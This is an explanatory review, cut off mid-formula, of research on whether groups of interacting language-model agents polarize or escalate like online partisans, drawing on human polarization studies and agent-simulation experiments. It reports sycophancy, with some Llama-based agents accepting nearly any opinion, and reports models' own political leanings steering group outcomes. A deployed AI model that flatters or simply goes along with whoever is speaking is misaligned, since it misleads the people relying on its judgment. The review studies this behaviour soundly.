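# Do interacting language model agents escalate and polarize like online partisans?

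## Escalation and polarization among people, and how to test for them in language models

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of human writing to continue or answer text. Researchers now run these models in groups, where they discuss abortion or climate policy, post on simulated social networks, bargain, or play the governments of rival nuclear states. In some experiments the models become hostile or split into camps, and the transcripts can look a lot like a political quarrel on Twitter. It is still unclear whether the resemblance extends beyond the transcripts. The question has some practical importance because developers already use models in teams, and one proposal for supervising AI, called debate, has two models argue for opposite answers so that a weaker judge can pick the right one.

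### Agents and personas

The participants in these experiments are agents, which here means language models that repeatedly receive messages or observations, keep some record of them, and act or reply. Twenty-five agents may all run on one model and differ only in the text they receive. A persona is the part of that text that describes whom the agent should speak as (age, party, beliefs). In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) built each persona from a role, a starting position on the topic, and a disposition, "firm" or "open", which determined whether the agent was instructed to show confirmation bias.

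Every model's answers tilt in some direction whatever persona it is given, and we call this tilt the model leaning. For example, an agent with the persona of a climate skeptic still runs on a model whose training may pull its answers toward the scientific consensus, and that pull can show after a few exchanges.

### What happens among people

Polarization has two meanings. Opinion polarization is the division of a population into camps with opposed and strongly held positions. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth toward their own side and their warmth toward the other. Pollsters measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) reviews earlier work and reports that affective polarization has clearly grown in the United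 States, mostly because dislike of the other party has deepened, but that political scientists still disagree about how far opinions have moved apart.

A person or agent radicalizes when their stated beliefs move toward an extreme and they become more willing to make sacrifices or fight for those beliefs. A group can radicalize without polarizing if everyone moves toward the same extreme.

The best-known explanation for online polarization is the echo chamber, a set of ties in which people hear mostly their own opinion repeated. Echo chambers can grow out of homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. Rathje and colleagues cite work suggesting that it has been exaggerated, and a finding that polarization grew most among older Americans, who use social media least. Hearing the other side doesn't reliably reduce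 polarization either. In a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, Republicans who followed a liberal bot on Twitter became more conservative. This is a backfire effect, in which hearing someone argue for a view moves a person away from it. Backfire doesn't always happen, since other experiments that showed people more content from the opposing party have lowered polarization.

Escalation is a sequence in which each side answers the other with something more hostile or forceful than before. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of attacks on journalists, tracked the toxicity of replies by their depth in the thread. Attackers were the most toxic group at the start, and both they and the bystanders became more toxic further down. The journalists' supporters appeared only in the early stages, which makes the result harder to interpret, because a thread can become more toxic either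 when its participants get angrier or when the milder ones leave.

People also tend to be somewhat more toxic when they reply across party lines. In *F\*\*\* You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) scored 2.4 million direct replies to political posts on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Under Republican posts, the median score was 0.263 for replies from Democrats and 0.164 for replies from Republicans. Under Democratic posts, it was 0.237 for replies from Republicans and 0.156 for replies from Democrats. The researchers call these differences small. They could not follow disputes as they developed because their data included few replies to replies.

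People are sometimes hostile without responding to an opponent. In *From toxicity to conformity*, Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500 million Telegram messages and found that most users match the toxicity level of whichever chat they are in. This is conformity, which here means adopting the surrounding opinion or manner because others hold it, whatever one's reasons for doing so. Conformity is an alternative explanation for much of what looks like retaliation, because a person who writes an insult in a chat full of insults may not be answering anyone in particular.

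### Two human benchmarks

Rathje and colleagues studied which political posts people share, using 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts from news outlets and members of Congress. They counted emotional words and words referring to liberals or conservatives in each post, then estimated how much each kind of word predicted shares, controlling for factors such as the account's number of followers. Each additional word about the other side was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share. The increase was 41% for media accounts and 99% for members of Congress. Words about one's own side did not reliably predict shares, and each negative emotional word was associated with an increase of only about 14%.

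Later papers sometimes misstate the size of this effect. Singh and colleagues report that posts about opponents get roughly four times the engagement of posts about one's own side. In the original paper, the odds of being shared are 2.3 times as high for posts that mention only opponents as for posts that mention only allies. The paper also includes a larger figure, 4.8, but it compares words about opponents with negative emotional words (67% against 14%).

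The researchers counted mentions of opponents, which don't always express animosity. One of the most shared liberal posts in their data, for example, announced in capitals that President Trump had been impeached. The evidence for animosity comes from Facebook reactions, where each word about the other side was also associated with slightly more than double the odds of an "angry" response. The data are correlational and come from the years before the 2020 election. A later study, *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, found the same general pattern in 2024, but expressions of solidarity with one's own side temporarily became much better predictors of engagement after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race.

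A field experiment on X from the summer of 2024 is a better benchmark for cause and effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American partisans who agreed to install a browser extension. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model scored each political post in a participant's feed for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that showed at least four. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

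Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their controls on the 100-point thermometer, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the national trend. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, but these changes appeared only in surveys inside the feed, not in the follow-up survey.

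These effects are modest, and the confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming). Still, the assignment was random and three quarters of the participants noticed no change in their experience of the site, so the result is unlikely to come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find. One exploratory finding fits poorly with Rathje and colleagues' results: the flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Posts about opponents seem to attract more engagement, but it is less certain that open hostility increases it further.

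### The worst-example loop

Neither benchmark explains why each side so often comes to know the other by its worst members. Scott Alexander proposed an explanation in two essays on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

The earlier one, *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), describes a variation on the straw man. A straw man is a terrible argument that nobody really holds, while a weak man is one that a few unrepresentative people do hold, and that a critic brings forward because it is easy to beat. Alexander's example is an atheist who argues against religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets funerals. The church really does this, so there is no falsehood to correct. The harm is that after enough such posts, readers who hear "religious" picture the picketers first, which Alexander calls re-centering a category. The practice of presenting the most extreme or foolish members of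 an opposing group as typical of it is commonly called nutpicking.

The essay also explains why moderates get drawn into the conflict. An ordinary churchgoer doesn't want to defend Westboro. But if outsiders judge believers as a group, making Westboro the face of religion harms the churchgoer too, who then has a reason to attack the critic. To the critic, this looks like support for the picketers. Alexander also recognizes that someone whose window the extremists broke is entitled to complain about them, even though the complaint will harm the moderates.

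*The Toxoplasma of Rage* (2014) adds an account of how such material spreads. *Toxoplasma* is a parasite that reproduces in cats, infects rats and changes the rats' behavior so that cats eat them. Alexander suggests that some quarrels have a similar life cycle, with two opposed groups as the hosts and each group's reaction carrying the quarrel to the other. The clearest case was the blogging site Tumblr, where users could answer a post only by republishing all of it to their own followers with a comment underneath. Every rebuttal therefore showed the original insult to a new audience, and if the rebuttal was rude enough, the first group passed it around next.

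Together, the essays describe a loop. Someone on one side behaves badly, and people on the other side circulate the incident as typical, with angry commentary. Moderates on the first side take the commentary as an attack on themselves and reply in kind, and the harshest of those replies becomes the next incident. The discussion forum The Motte, in the rules above its *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 11, 2025*, similarly warns its members that angry rhetoric "becomes in turn a new example of bad behavior" for opponents to highlight.

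The essays offer thin evidence. Alexander argues from the traffic of a single blog and from notorious controversies, which people would remember whether or not the theory were true. Later research supports separate links in the cycle. Rathje and colleagues found that posts about opponents spread further, and Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing hostile posts makes people feel colder toward the other party. Fulay and Roy (2023), in *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen*, found that the most prolific tenth of partisan users wrote 44% of the negative political tweets in their sample and 52% of the negative Reddit comments. Neutral political posts were nearly as concentrated, at 38% and 43%, so this partly reflects online posting in general. None of these studies follows a single quarrel through the whole cycle.

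The loop can also run without anyone changing their mind about policy. Alexander's example is the 2014 police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. After months of furious argument, a large majority of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, wanted police to wear body cameras, much as they had before. Over the same months, the share who thought well of race relations fell ten points, to its lowest in twenty years. Alexander admits that some of the earlier camera figures came from informal website polls, but a pattern of affective polarization with little opinion polarization is plausible.

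### Four questions to put to the agents

An experiment on agents can therefore go wrong by measuring one of these things and reporting another. Four questions are worth keeping apart.

*Do opinions move apart?* Experimenters usually place each agent's stance on a numerical scale, say from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and follow the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2,$$

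where $x_i$ is the stance of agent $i$, $\bar{x}$ the average stance and $N$ the number of agents. The variance is 0 when all agents agree and 1 when half of them sit at each pole. A low value can mean that the group met in the middle or that it marched together to one end, so the distance of stances from neutral needs reporting too.

*Does hostility rise turn by turn?* In an escalating conversation, each reply is harsher than the message it answers. An agent told to play a furious partisan will be rude in its first message, so constant rudeness does not show escalation. Escalation is easier to study in agents than in people because the experimenter can keep the same participants in the conversation to the end.

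*Do agents single out the other side's worst examples?* Testing this requires a known pool of messages for agents to choose from. If 10% of the other camp's messages are abusive, but 50% of the ones an agent quotes or reposts are abusive, the agent is selecting for abuse. Without a known pool, researchers cannot tell whether an agent is selecting abusive messages or repeating a stereotype that the model learned in training and would have repeated about any opponent.

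The question experiments most easily get wrong is whether the effect comes from the interaction at all, or from the prompt and the model's own leaning.

### Why a control without interaction

Suppose two agents start at opposite ends of a five-point scale, −2 and +2, and move to −1 and +1 after one exchange. They may have persuaded each other, each moving a quarter of the way toward the other's position. But the same result would occur if the model's leaning were 0 and each agent ignored the other and moved halfway toward that leaning. The transcript of that conversation is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

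In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) split the opinion shifts in two-agent conversations into a pull toward the other speaker and several biases. For most of the six models they tried, the strongest force was the model's own leaning, which largely matched what it answered when asked alone. The models also had a weaker tendency to agree with whatever statement the question contained, so the researchers asked each question in both a positive and a negated form.

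The remedy is to run the same agents without each other. In the design of Fadel and colleagues, every agent writes an opening statement, and the experiment then splits. In the group run, agents read their neighbors' messages before each new reply. In the solo run, the same agents, starting from the same statements, reread only their own earlier text. The effect of interaction is the difference at the end,

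$$C = \sigma^2_{\text{solo}} - \sigma^2_{\text{group}},$$

which is positive if the group finished with less variety than its members would have had alone. The subtraction changes the result a good deal: the solo agents had already lost 44% of their variance on average with nobody to talk to, although most groups lost more still. An experiment that finds agents moving apart needs the same correction in the other direction, since an agent that keeps rereading its own one-sided arguments might harden unaided.

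Comparing an interacting run with a solo run cannot separate the effect of the persona from the model's own leaning, because both are present in both runs. To separate them, the experimenter has to change the persona or swap the model. The comparison also cannot show whether an agent that moved toward its neighbors was persuaded by their reasons or simply conformed. It barely works for hostility, since an agent running alone has no one to insult. A scripted opponent that stays civil throughout provides a better comparison. If the agent's replies still get harsher, the opponent's provocation is not the cause.

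## Groups of agents exchanging opinions on a fixed network

When agents only exchange opinions, with no feed to rank the messages and no choice of whom to follow, they usually end up agreeing. They often settle on a position at one end of the opinion scale, and that position often reflects the model's own leaning more than the agents' arguments. Separate camps survive mainly when the experimenter tells agents to ignore opposing evidence or has them hear mostly from agents who agree with them.

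### Early experiments

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, gave ten agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, personas and starting opinions spread evenly from −2 to +2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about a claim and another read it and reacted. All 15 topics had a known answer, and the researchers wrote a true and a false version of each claim (for example, that global warming is real or that it is a conspiracy). The standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from 1.49 to 0.60 for false claims and 0.66 for true ones. The average opinion moved toward the truth in both cases, to −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones.

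Persuasion can't explain much of this. In one run, all ten agents began as firm believers in the climate conspiracy, yet they finished at an average of −1.3. Agents that answered repeated questions without interacting drifted the same way.

When the prompt instead told agents to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs", the final standard deviation of their opinions was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones, compared with 1.49 at the start. The instruction mostly kept agents from converging rather than driving them further apart, though Chuang and colleagues call the result fragmentation.

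In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), agents formed camps without such an instruction. One hundred agents discussed whether AI should have human rights, and in each of ten turns every agent read the opinions of five others. A parameter controlled how strongly the selection favored agents with similar opinions. When that preference was weaker, an average of 99 of the 100 GPT-4 agents finished at "absolutely must not give". When it was stronger, 55 finished there and 45 at "absolutely must give".

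Ohagi's method of drawing the five partners explains much of this. The formula favored more extreme agents on the same side, so at the stronger setting an agent mildly opposed to AI rights was about six times as likely to draw a given absolute opponent as a given mild supporter. GPT-4 agents roughly blended their own stance with the average of what they read. If most of what an agent reads is more extreme than its own view, blending is enough to make its view more extreme, without any backfire effect or hostility. Ohagi had given the most extreme agents emotional opening arguments, but after a single turn the agents had replaced them with polite ones.

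In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after every part has been replaced. One agent argued its view and another could accept, reject or ignore it. Accepting moved the listener one step toward the speaker on a seven-point scale, and rejecting moved it one step away, so arguments could backfire. Even so, the population converged on agreeing with the statement under debate in almost every setting, including when half the agents started at each extreme. This happened whether the statement was that the ship was the same or that it was different, an agreement bias that Brockers and colleagues also describe.

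The first version of Cau and Pansanella (2025) attributed its results to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with whoever is speaking. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, rejects that explanation because agents accepted opinions more readily when these agreed with the statement under discussion. That describes the agents running on Mistral quite well. But the agents running on Meta's Llama accepted almost any opinion at a high rate, at least in the first version's figures, so sycophancy remains a reasonable description of their behavior.

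In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, repeated the ship debate on fixed networks with five levels of homophily. Opinions converged more easily when ties connected the camps, and strong homophily could preserve separate opinions. The two models they used also behaved differently on comparable networks, so network structure alone didn't determine the outcome.

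### Friendly and unfriendly ties

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment and fitted an equation to the results. The main experiment had 9,600 communities, four for each combination of four small models, 60 questions and ten networks. A community normally had 32 agents, all running the same model. Each agent gave an opening answer, and the agents then exchanged messages for eight rounds.

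Forty of the questions were competition mathematics problems with two possible answers. The other 20 were political statements that agents could only agree or disagree with, such as "Stricter gun control laws would reduce violent crime rates". For the political statements, each persona was a short profile based on a real survey respondent. For the mathematics problems, each agent instead received the worked solution to a different problem, so that agents varied in expertise.

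Two agents could have a friendly tie, an unfriendly tie or none, and the ties stayed the same throughout a run. On most of the networks, the researchers chose at random which agents were tied and whether each tie was friendly, and agents had three or four neighbors on average. The prompt sorted incoming messages under two headings, for sources the agent "tends to agree with" and sources it "tends to disagree with". These labels did not depend on the personas, so an agent with a very liberal persona could receive conservative messages under the "tends to agree with" heading.

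In each round, an agent read its neighbors' latest messages and gave a one-word answer. The researchers sampled this answer five times and took the average as the agent's opinion, so an agent that answered "agree" four times out of five had an opinion of +0.6. The agent then wrote two sentences defending its majority answer. It kept no record of earlier rounds, including its own previous answers.

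### Indifference, polarization and consensus

El and colleagues describe each community with two numbers. If $o_i$ is the opinion of agent $i$ and there are $N$ agents, then the *net opinion* $n$ and the *conviction* $c$ are

$$n=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i, \qquad c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i^2 .$$

Net opinion $n$ measures which way the group leans, and conviction $c$ measures how far its members are from neutral, whichever side they are on. The variance of the opinions is $c-n^2$.

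A group in *consensus* has high conviction and a net opinion near +1 or −1. A *polarized* group also has high conviction, but its net opinion is near zero because the two sides cancel out. An *indifferent* group has a net opinion near zero because its members are close to neutral. If 16 agents always answer "agree" and 16 always answer "disagree", then $n=0$ and $c=1$. If all 32 waver, half at +0.2 and half at −0.2, then $n$ is still 0 but $c$ is only 0.04.

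Conviction rose over the eight rounds for all four models and both kinds of question. Indifference became rarer and consensus steadily more common.

The counts of "polarized" communities need more caution, because the researchers set the cutoffs so that each regime would contain about a third of the observations for a given model and type of question. For Gemma, a small Google model, a community working on mathematics needed a net opinion above 0.994 to count as a consensus. The 32 agents together cast 160 votes per round, and a single dissenting vote lowers the net opinion to 0.9875, so a nearly unanimous community could count as polarized. The cutoff for GPT-4o-mini on politics was 0.375, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "polarized".

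A simpler classification in the same paper avoids the problem by treating any net opinion between −0.2 and +0.2 as a split. By that measure, the most common outcomes were unremarkable, and many groups kept the majority they started with. But the opening majority dissolved or flipped in up to 11 or 12% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen.

### A rule for changing sides

To predict who would switch, El and colleagues borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighboring atoms in a magnet line up. Write an agent's majority answer as $s_i=+1$ or $-1$. Let $J_{ij}$ be +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie, and let $g_i$ be the agent's predisposition on the question. The model assigns each pattern of answers an "energy",

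$$E=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}J_{ij}s_is_j-\sum_i g_is_i ,$$

which is low when agents match their friendly neighbors, oppose their unfriendly ones and follow their own predispositions. (The factor of one half is there because the double sum counts every pair twice.)

Now hold everyone except agent $i$ fixed. The terms that contain $s_i$ add up to $-s_if_i$, where

$$f_i=\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j+g_i .$$

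Choosing −1 instead of +1 therefore costs $2f_i$ in energy. The physics assumes that a state with energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where a larger $\beta$ leaves less to chance. The probability that the agent answers +1 is then

$$P(s_i=+1)=\frac{e^{\beta f_i}}{e^{\beta f_i}+e^{-\beta f_i}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta f_i}} .$$

This is the logistic function, $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$, evaluated at $h=2\beta f_i$. It equals 0.5 when the pressures cancel and approaches 0 or 1 as one side increasingly outweighs the other.

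In this form, an unfriendly neighbor must push exactly as hard as a friendly one pulls. For some models that version predicted little better than chance, so El and colleagues let the strengths differ. With the constants absorbed into the weights and the predisposition, their final rule amounts to

$$P\big(s_i(t+1)=+1\big)=\sigma\Big(w_F\sum_{\text{friendly}}s_j(t)+w_U\sum_{\text{unfriendly}}s_j(t)+g_i\Big).$$

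$w_F$ is the weight of a friendly neighbor's answer, and $w_U$ is the weight of an unfriendly neighbor's. If $w_U$ is negative, agents move away from their unfriendly neighbors, which is a backfire effect. If it is positive, agents move toward those neighbors despite supposedly disagreeing with them.

As an invented example, suppose an agent has no predisposition, two friendly neighbors at +1 and three unfriendly neighbors at −1. Each friendly neighbor has a weight of 0.5, so together they contribute +1. If each unfriendly neighbor has a weight of 0.1, the three unfriendly neighbors contribute −0.3 and make the agent less sure of its friends' answer. The total is then 0.7, and the chance of answering +1 is about 0.67. If the weight is −0.4 instead, they contribute +1.2 and make the agent surer of its friends' answer. The total is then 2.2, and the chance rises to about 0.90.

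Fitting the rule to the transcripts gave these weights:

| Model | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Only GPT-4o-mini on political statements shows a clear backfire effect, and even there one friendly neighbor outweighs six unfriendly ones. In most other cases, agents moved slightly toward the sources they were supposed to disagree with. Repulsion this weak can't keep two camps apart, but the camps could still persist if their members had strong and opposite predispositions.

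El and colleagues also asked why groups don't stay undecided. They divided the total inside the logistic function by a "temperature" and looked for the value at which the group's lean became most unstable. Raising this temperature makes the simulated agents more random without changing the language models. All the fitted communities were below that value, where behavior is more orderly. An agent that agrees with its neighbors then rarely drifts away by chance, so small agreements tend to grow.

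Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, that naive averaging models fail to track how opinions change in networks of language models. One reason may be that an average cannot leave the range of the opinions that went into it. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), some model families left that range because they were pulled toward an anchor that differed from their opening opinion. The climate believers in the experiment by Chuang and colleagues did much the same.

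### How well the rule predicts

Agents seldom change sides, so always predicting "no change" would be right most of the time. El and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy separately for agents that switched to +1, switched to −1, stayed at +1 and stayed at −1, then averaged the four results. Always predicting no change scores exactly 50% on this measure.

On questions left out of the fitting, the rule scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead. When the researchers gave it only the opening answers and ran it for all eight rounds, it scored 61% to 77%. For GPT-4o-mini, they also tested the rule on kinds of network it had not been fitted to, where it scored 85% to 98% one round ahead and 60% to 89% over the full run.

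These are good results for an equation that ignores everything the agents wrote. But knowing which agents are connected helps less over a whole run. By ordinary accuracy, a simpler rule, in which each agent follows the average of the whole group, did slightly better on mathematics for Gemma and Qwen. Any rule's accuracy is also limited, because repeat runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

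The four main models are small, so the researchers tested newer, stronger ones. They gave each of the 32 personas to two agents, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and connected all 64 agents in one network. When predicting one round ahead, the equation scored 81.9% on politics and 80.0% on mathematics. Over the full run, it scored 70.4% on politics and 67.4% on mathematics, where the simpler group-average rule scored 70.9%. These results suggest that the equation carries over to mixed groups of stronger models, but the test used the same network for fitting and testing, with one run per question. The paper reports only prediction scores for these groups, so it doesn't show whether they also became more accurate or drifted politically.

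### More correct on mathematics, further right on politics

On the mathematics problems, groups of all four main models switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. The gain was largest for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen. Llama's groups also drifted toward one of the two answer codes regardless of the question. The share leaning toward +1 fell from 39% to 16%, although +1 was correct half the time.

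El and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the influence of correct neighbors. When they fitted separate weights for correct and incorrect neighbors, a friendly neighbor with the right answer counted roughly 11 to 17% more than one with the wrong answer. Correct agents may give better reasons, but the language model's own leaning toward the right answer could produce much the same fit, because extra weight for correct neighbors is algebraically the same as a constant push toward the truth that grows with the number of ties.

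The groups' improvement may also have a more ordinary explanation. The agents were told to give a gut answer without working through the problem, but each message had to include the agent's strongest reason. From the second answer onward, agents could therefore read a little written reasoning that they had not been allowed to produce for themselves. The researchers note that models often do better with more computation, and suspect that these groups benefit in a similar way. A fairer test of discussion would compare the group with a single agent free to think for just as long.

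Political questions have no correct answer, so the researchers counted how many groups leaned right. They used 12 statements, six that a right-leaning person would agree with and six that a left-leaning person would. The right-leaning share rose from 75% to 96% among Gemma groups, from 52% to 67% among Qwen groups, and from 30% to 37% among GPT-4o-mini groups. Llama stayed at around 53%. The GPT-4o-mini shift is small and toward an even split, so it might only reflect a weakening of the initial lean. That explanation doesn't fit Gemma and Qwen, which started at or above the midpoint and moved further from it.

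The experiment has no run in which agents answer alone, but the opening answers can serve as that baseline. Since the agents remember nothing, an agent that received no messages would see the same prompt every round and should keep answering the same way. So the messages, or at least their presence in the prompt, did change the agents' answers. It is less clear whether the political arguments caused the change, because the experiment has no condition with neutral or scrambled messages. Twelve statements are also too few to establish that these models generally shift to the political right when they talk. The researchers picked the questions on which agents' answers varied most from sample to sample, which makes change easier to see but leaves out topics on which a model's answers vary little.

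### What the labels and the two-way answers contribute

Agents gave friendly neighbors more weight partly because the prompt told them which sources they tended to agree with. Every condition in the experiment included the headings that identified these sources, so the fitted weights can't show how agents would treat allies and opponents they had to recognize for themselves. The more informative result is that agents only partly followed the instruction. An agent that simply followed the labels would have moved away from its unfriendly neighbors, and most didn't.

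The agents also had to choose between two answers, so one that came to favor a compromise on gun control could not say so, and the experiment would record it as agreeing, disagreeing or wavering. High conviction here means that a model gives the same answer five times in a row, which measures consistency and tells us little about whether the agent's position has become more extreme. Adding relevant text to a prompt might alone make a model's answers more consistent.

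In the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, which included a solo control, 25 agents read unlabeled messages from their neighbors for ten rounds, and a separate model scored each text on a scale with intermediate positions. The group ended with less variety than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side, and groups generally finished more extreme than the solo agents did. Consensus at one end of the scale can therefore form without friendly labels or two-way answers. The shape of the network changed how often each outcome occurred but didn't determine which one occurred, and the one clear difference between networks might reflect only how many neighbors each agent had.

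Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways to slow the collapse. One had agents form a private opinion before writing a public one, and another made them reason from an everyday concern of their assigned role. The most successful had each agent answer twice, with the arguments for one side listed first and then last. The agent changed its stance only if both answers moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. This method also brought back earlier arguments for a side that had nearly vanished. All three usually preserved some variety of opinion, but they mostly delayed its loss by about one round, and none prevented it. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may keep their variety longer.

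### Mixed and uniform personalities

How a group's opinions change could also depend on who is in it. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the personalities of agents in 991 simulated societies of 100 members each, using six models and six political topics. Each agent had a score for each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and Bin Tareaf changed either the average level of a trait or how much the agents differed from each other. These societies had a ranked feed and agents could follow and unfollow one another, so the results don't isolate the effect of personality on a fixed network.

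Societies with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less divided into separate camps. In the uniform societies, agents held similar opinions and heard only from those who shared them. Bin Tareaf calls these societies "consensual echo chambers". Measuring only the variance of opinions would have made them appear less polarized than the varied societies.

Greater openness was associated with more polarization when agents were disagreeable and less when they were agreeable. This pattern also appeared in a second family of models, but the main model's estimate depends heavily on a few observations.

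None of the polarization measures predicted worse performance on the group's estimation and decision tasks, although Bin Tareaf had expected less polarized societies to be worse at solving problems together. Societies with more exchange between the camps were more accurate, the only one of four such associations to remain after statistical controls. This association comes from comparing societies with different mixes of personality, so it doesn't establish that getting a particular group to talk across its divide would make that group more accurate.

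## A thousand agents choosing whom to talk to

Agents that can choose their contacts are more likely to split into two lasting camps than agents on a fixed network, which usually end up agreeing. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents argue about politics and decide whether to keep talking to one another. Most agents moved away from neutral and gathered on both the left and the right.

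The first version of the paper, *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), claimed that the agents' polarization closely resembled that of people. The version in *Nature Communications* drops "human-like" from the title and presents its results on reducing polarization as hypotheses for further research.

### What the agents do in each round

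Each run dealt with one of three issues: support for the Democrats or the Republicans, gun control, or a ban on abortion. Each agent had one of five opinions (left, moderate left, neutral, moderate right or right) but no age, job or life story. At the start, 40% of the agents were neutral, 20% moderate left, 20% moderate right, 10% left and 10% right. Each agent had about four contacts.

A round has three stages. In *self-expression*, an agent writes a message of about 50 words supporting its current opinion, in response to a prompt for a tweet "to persuade yourself".

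In *communication*, the agent sees the opinion and supporting message of one of its contacts and says whether it would enjoy sharing more thoughts with that person. If it declines, the program assigns it a random new partner. The agent can then write a short message to persuade its partner, and the two remain linked for the next round.

In *opinion update*, the agent reads the messages from its contacts, picks one of the five opinions and gives its reasons. Those reasons become its supporting message in the next round.

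Agents therefore can't search the population for allies. They can only replace a contact with a stranger, who may or may not agree with them. But if they tend to keep the contacts they agree with and drop the others, after enough rounds most of their contacts will be allies.

### Two camps that leaned left

After about 40 rounds, the share of neutral agents had fallen from 40% to 22.5% on party support, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion. The left-leaning camp was larger than the right-leaning one on all three issues.

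To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already shared an opinion and had one send the other a single message. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Neither agent in a pair was supposed to argue for the other side, so the switches suggest that the model itself leans left.

Some agents changed their views in ways that are hard to explain as persuasion. In an example from the first version, a right-leaning agent read a friend's praise of conservatives for supporting economic growth, personal responsibility and individual freedom. It then moved left, on the grounds that liberals better matched those same values.

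The research group NERDS (2026) describes a similar drift in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*. Agents that started with the same view on a divisive topic moved away from it as they talked, often toward liberal positions. Standard tests, which question one model at a time, did not detect this bias.

Piao and colleagues then added a self-check to all three stages. After writing a message or changing its opinion, an agent had to judge whether the result was consistent with its current position and the messages it had received, and try again if not. The check reduced inconsistency by 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue. The population still split, but the camps were now about equal in size. Piao and colleagues conclude that the polarization comes from interaction rather than from the model's bias.

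That conclusion is too strong. Even on the best issue, nearly half of the inconsistency remained. Besides removing mistakes, the check asks an agent that has changed its mind whether the change is "plausible and valid", and an agent that keeps failing has to sit out the stage. On average, more than 60% of opinion updates needed at least one retry. Rejecting so many changes of mind may help to preserve a right-leaning camp that the model's leaning would otherwise have worn down.

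Which camp was larger also depended on the model. The left-leaning camp was larger with GPT-4o and the Chinese model ChatGLM, while the right-leaning camp was larger with Llama-3.

### Who talked to whom

The share of interactions between agents in the same camp rose by between 156.8% and 382.7%, ending at between 48.5% and 88.3%. Part of this increase came from neutral agents joining a camp, which raises the share even if agents pair at random. With 30% of agents on each side at the start, random pairing would put 0.3² + 0.3² = 18% of contacts within a camp. If the neutral agents then split evenly between the two camps, it would put 50% there. But agents also became more likely to interact with similar agents than chance would predict, as shown by assortativity, a measure of this tendency, which became positive on all three issues.

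The agents' opinions of one another probably contributed. When Piao and colleagues asked agents to rate others from 1 to 5 and describe them in five adjectives, they gave opponents the lowest ratings and used words such as "rigid" and "opinionated". This affective polarization was mild, since most descriptions were positive overall.

The best evidence that choosing partners matters is that balanced camps formed only when agents could choose. When agents had to keep their initial contacts, or met random partners every round, one side grew to about 75% of the population.

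The evidence for echo chambers is harder to interpret. Piao and colleagues score polarization as the average distance from neutral,

$$s=\sum_{k=-2}^{2}|k|\,f_k ,$$

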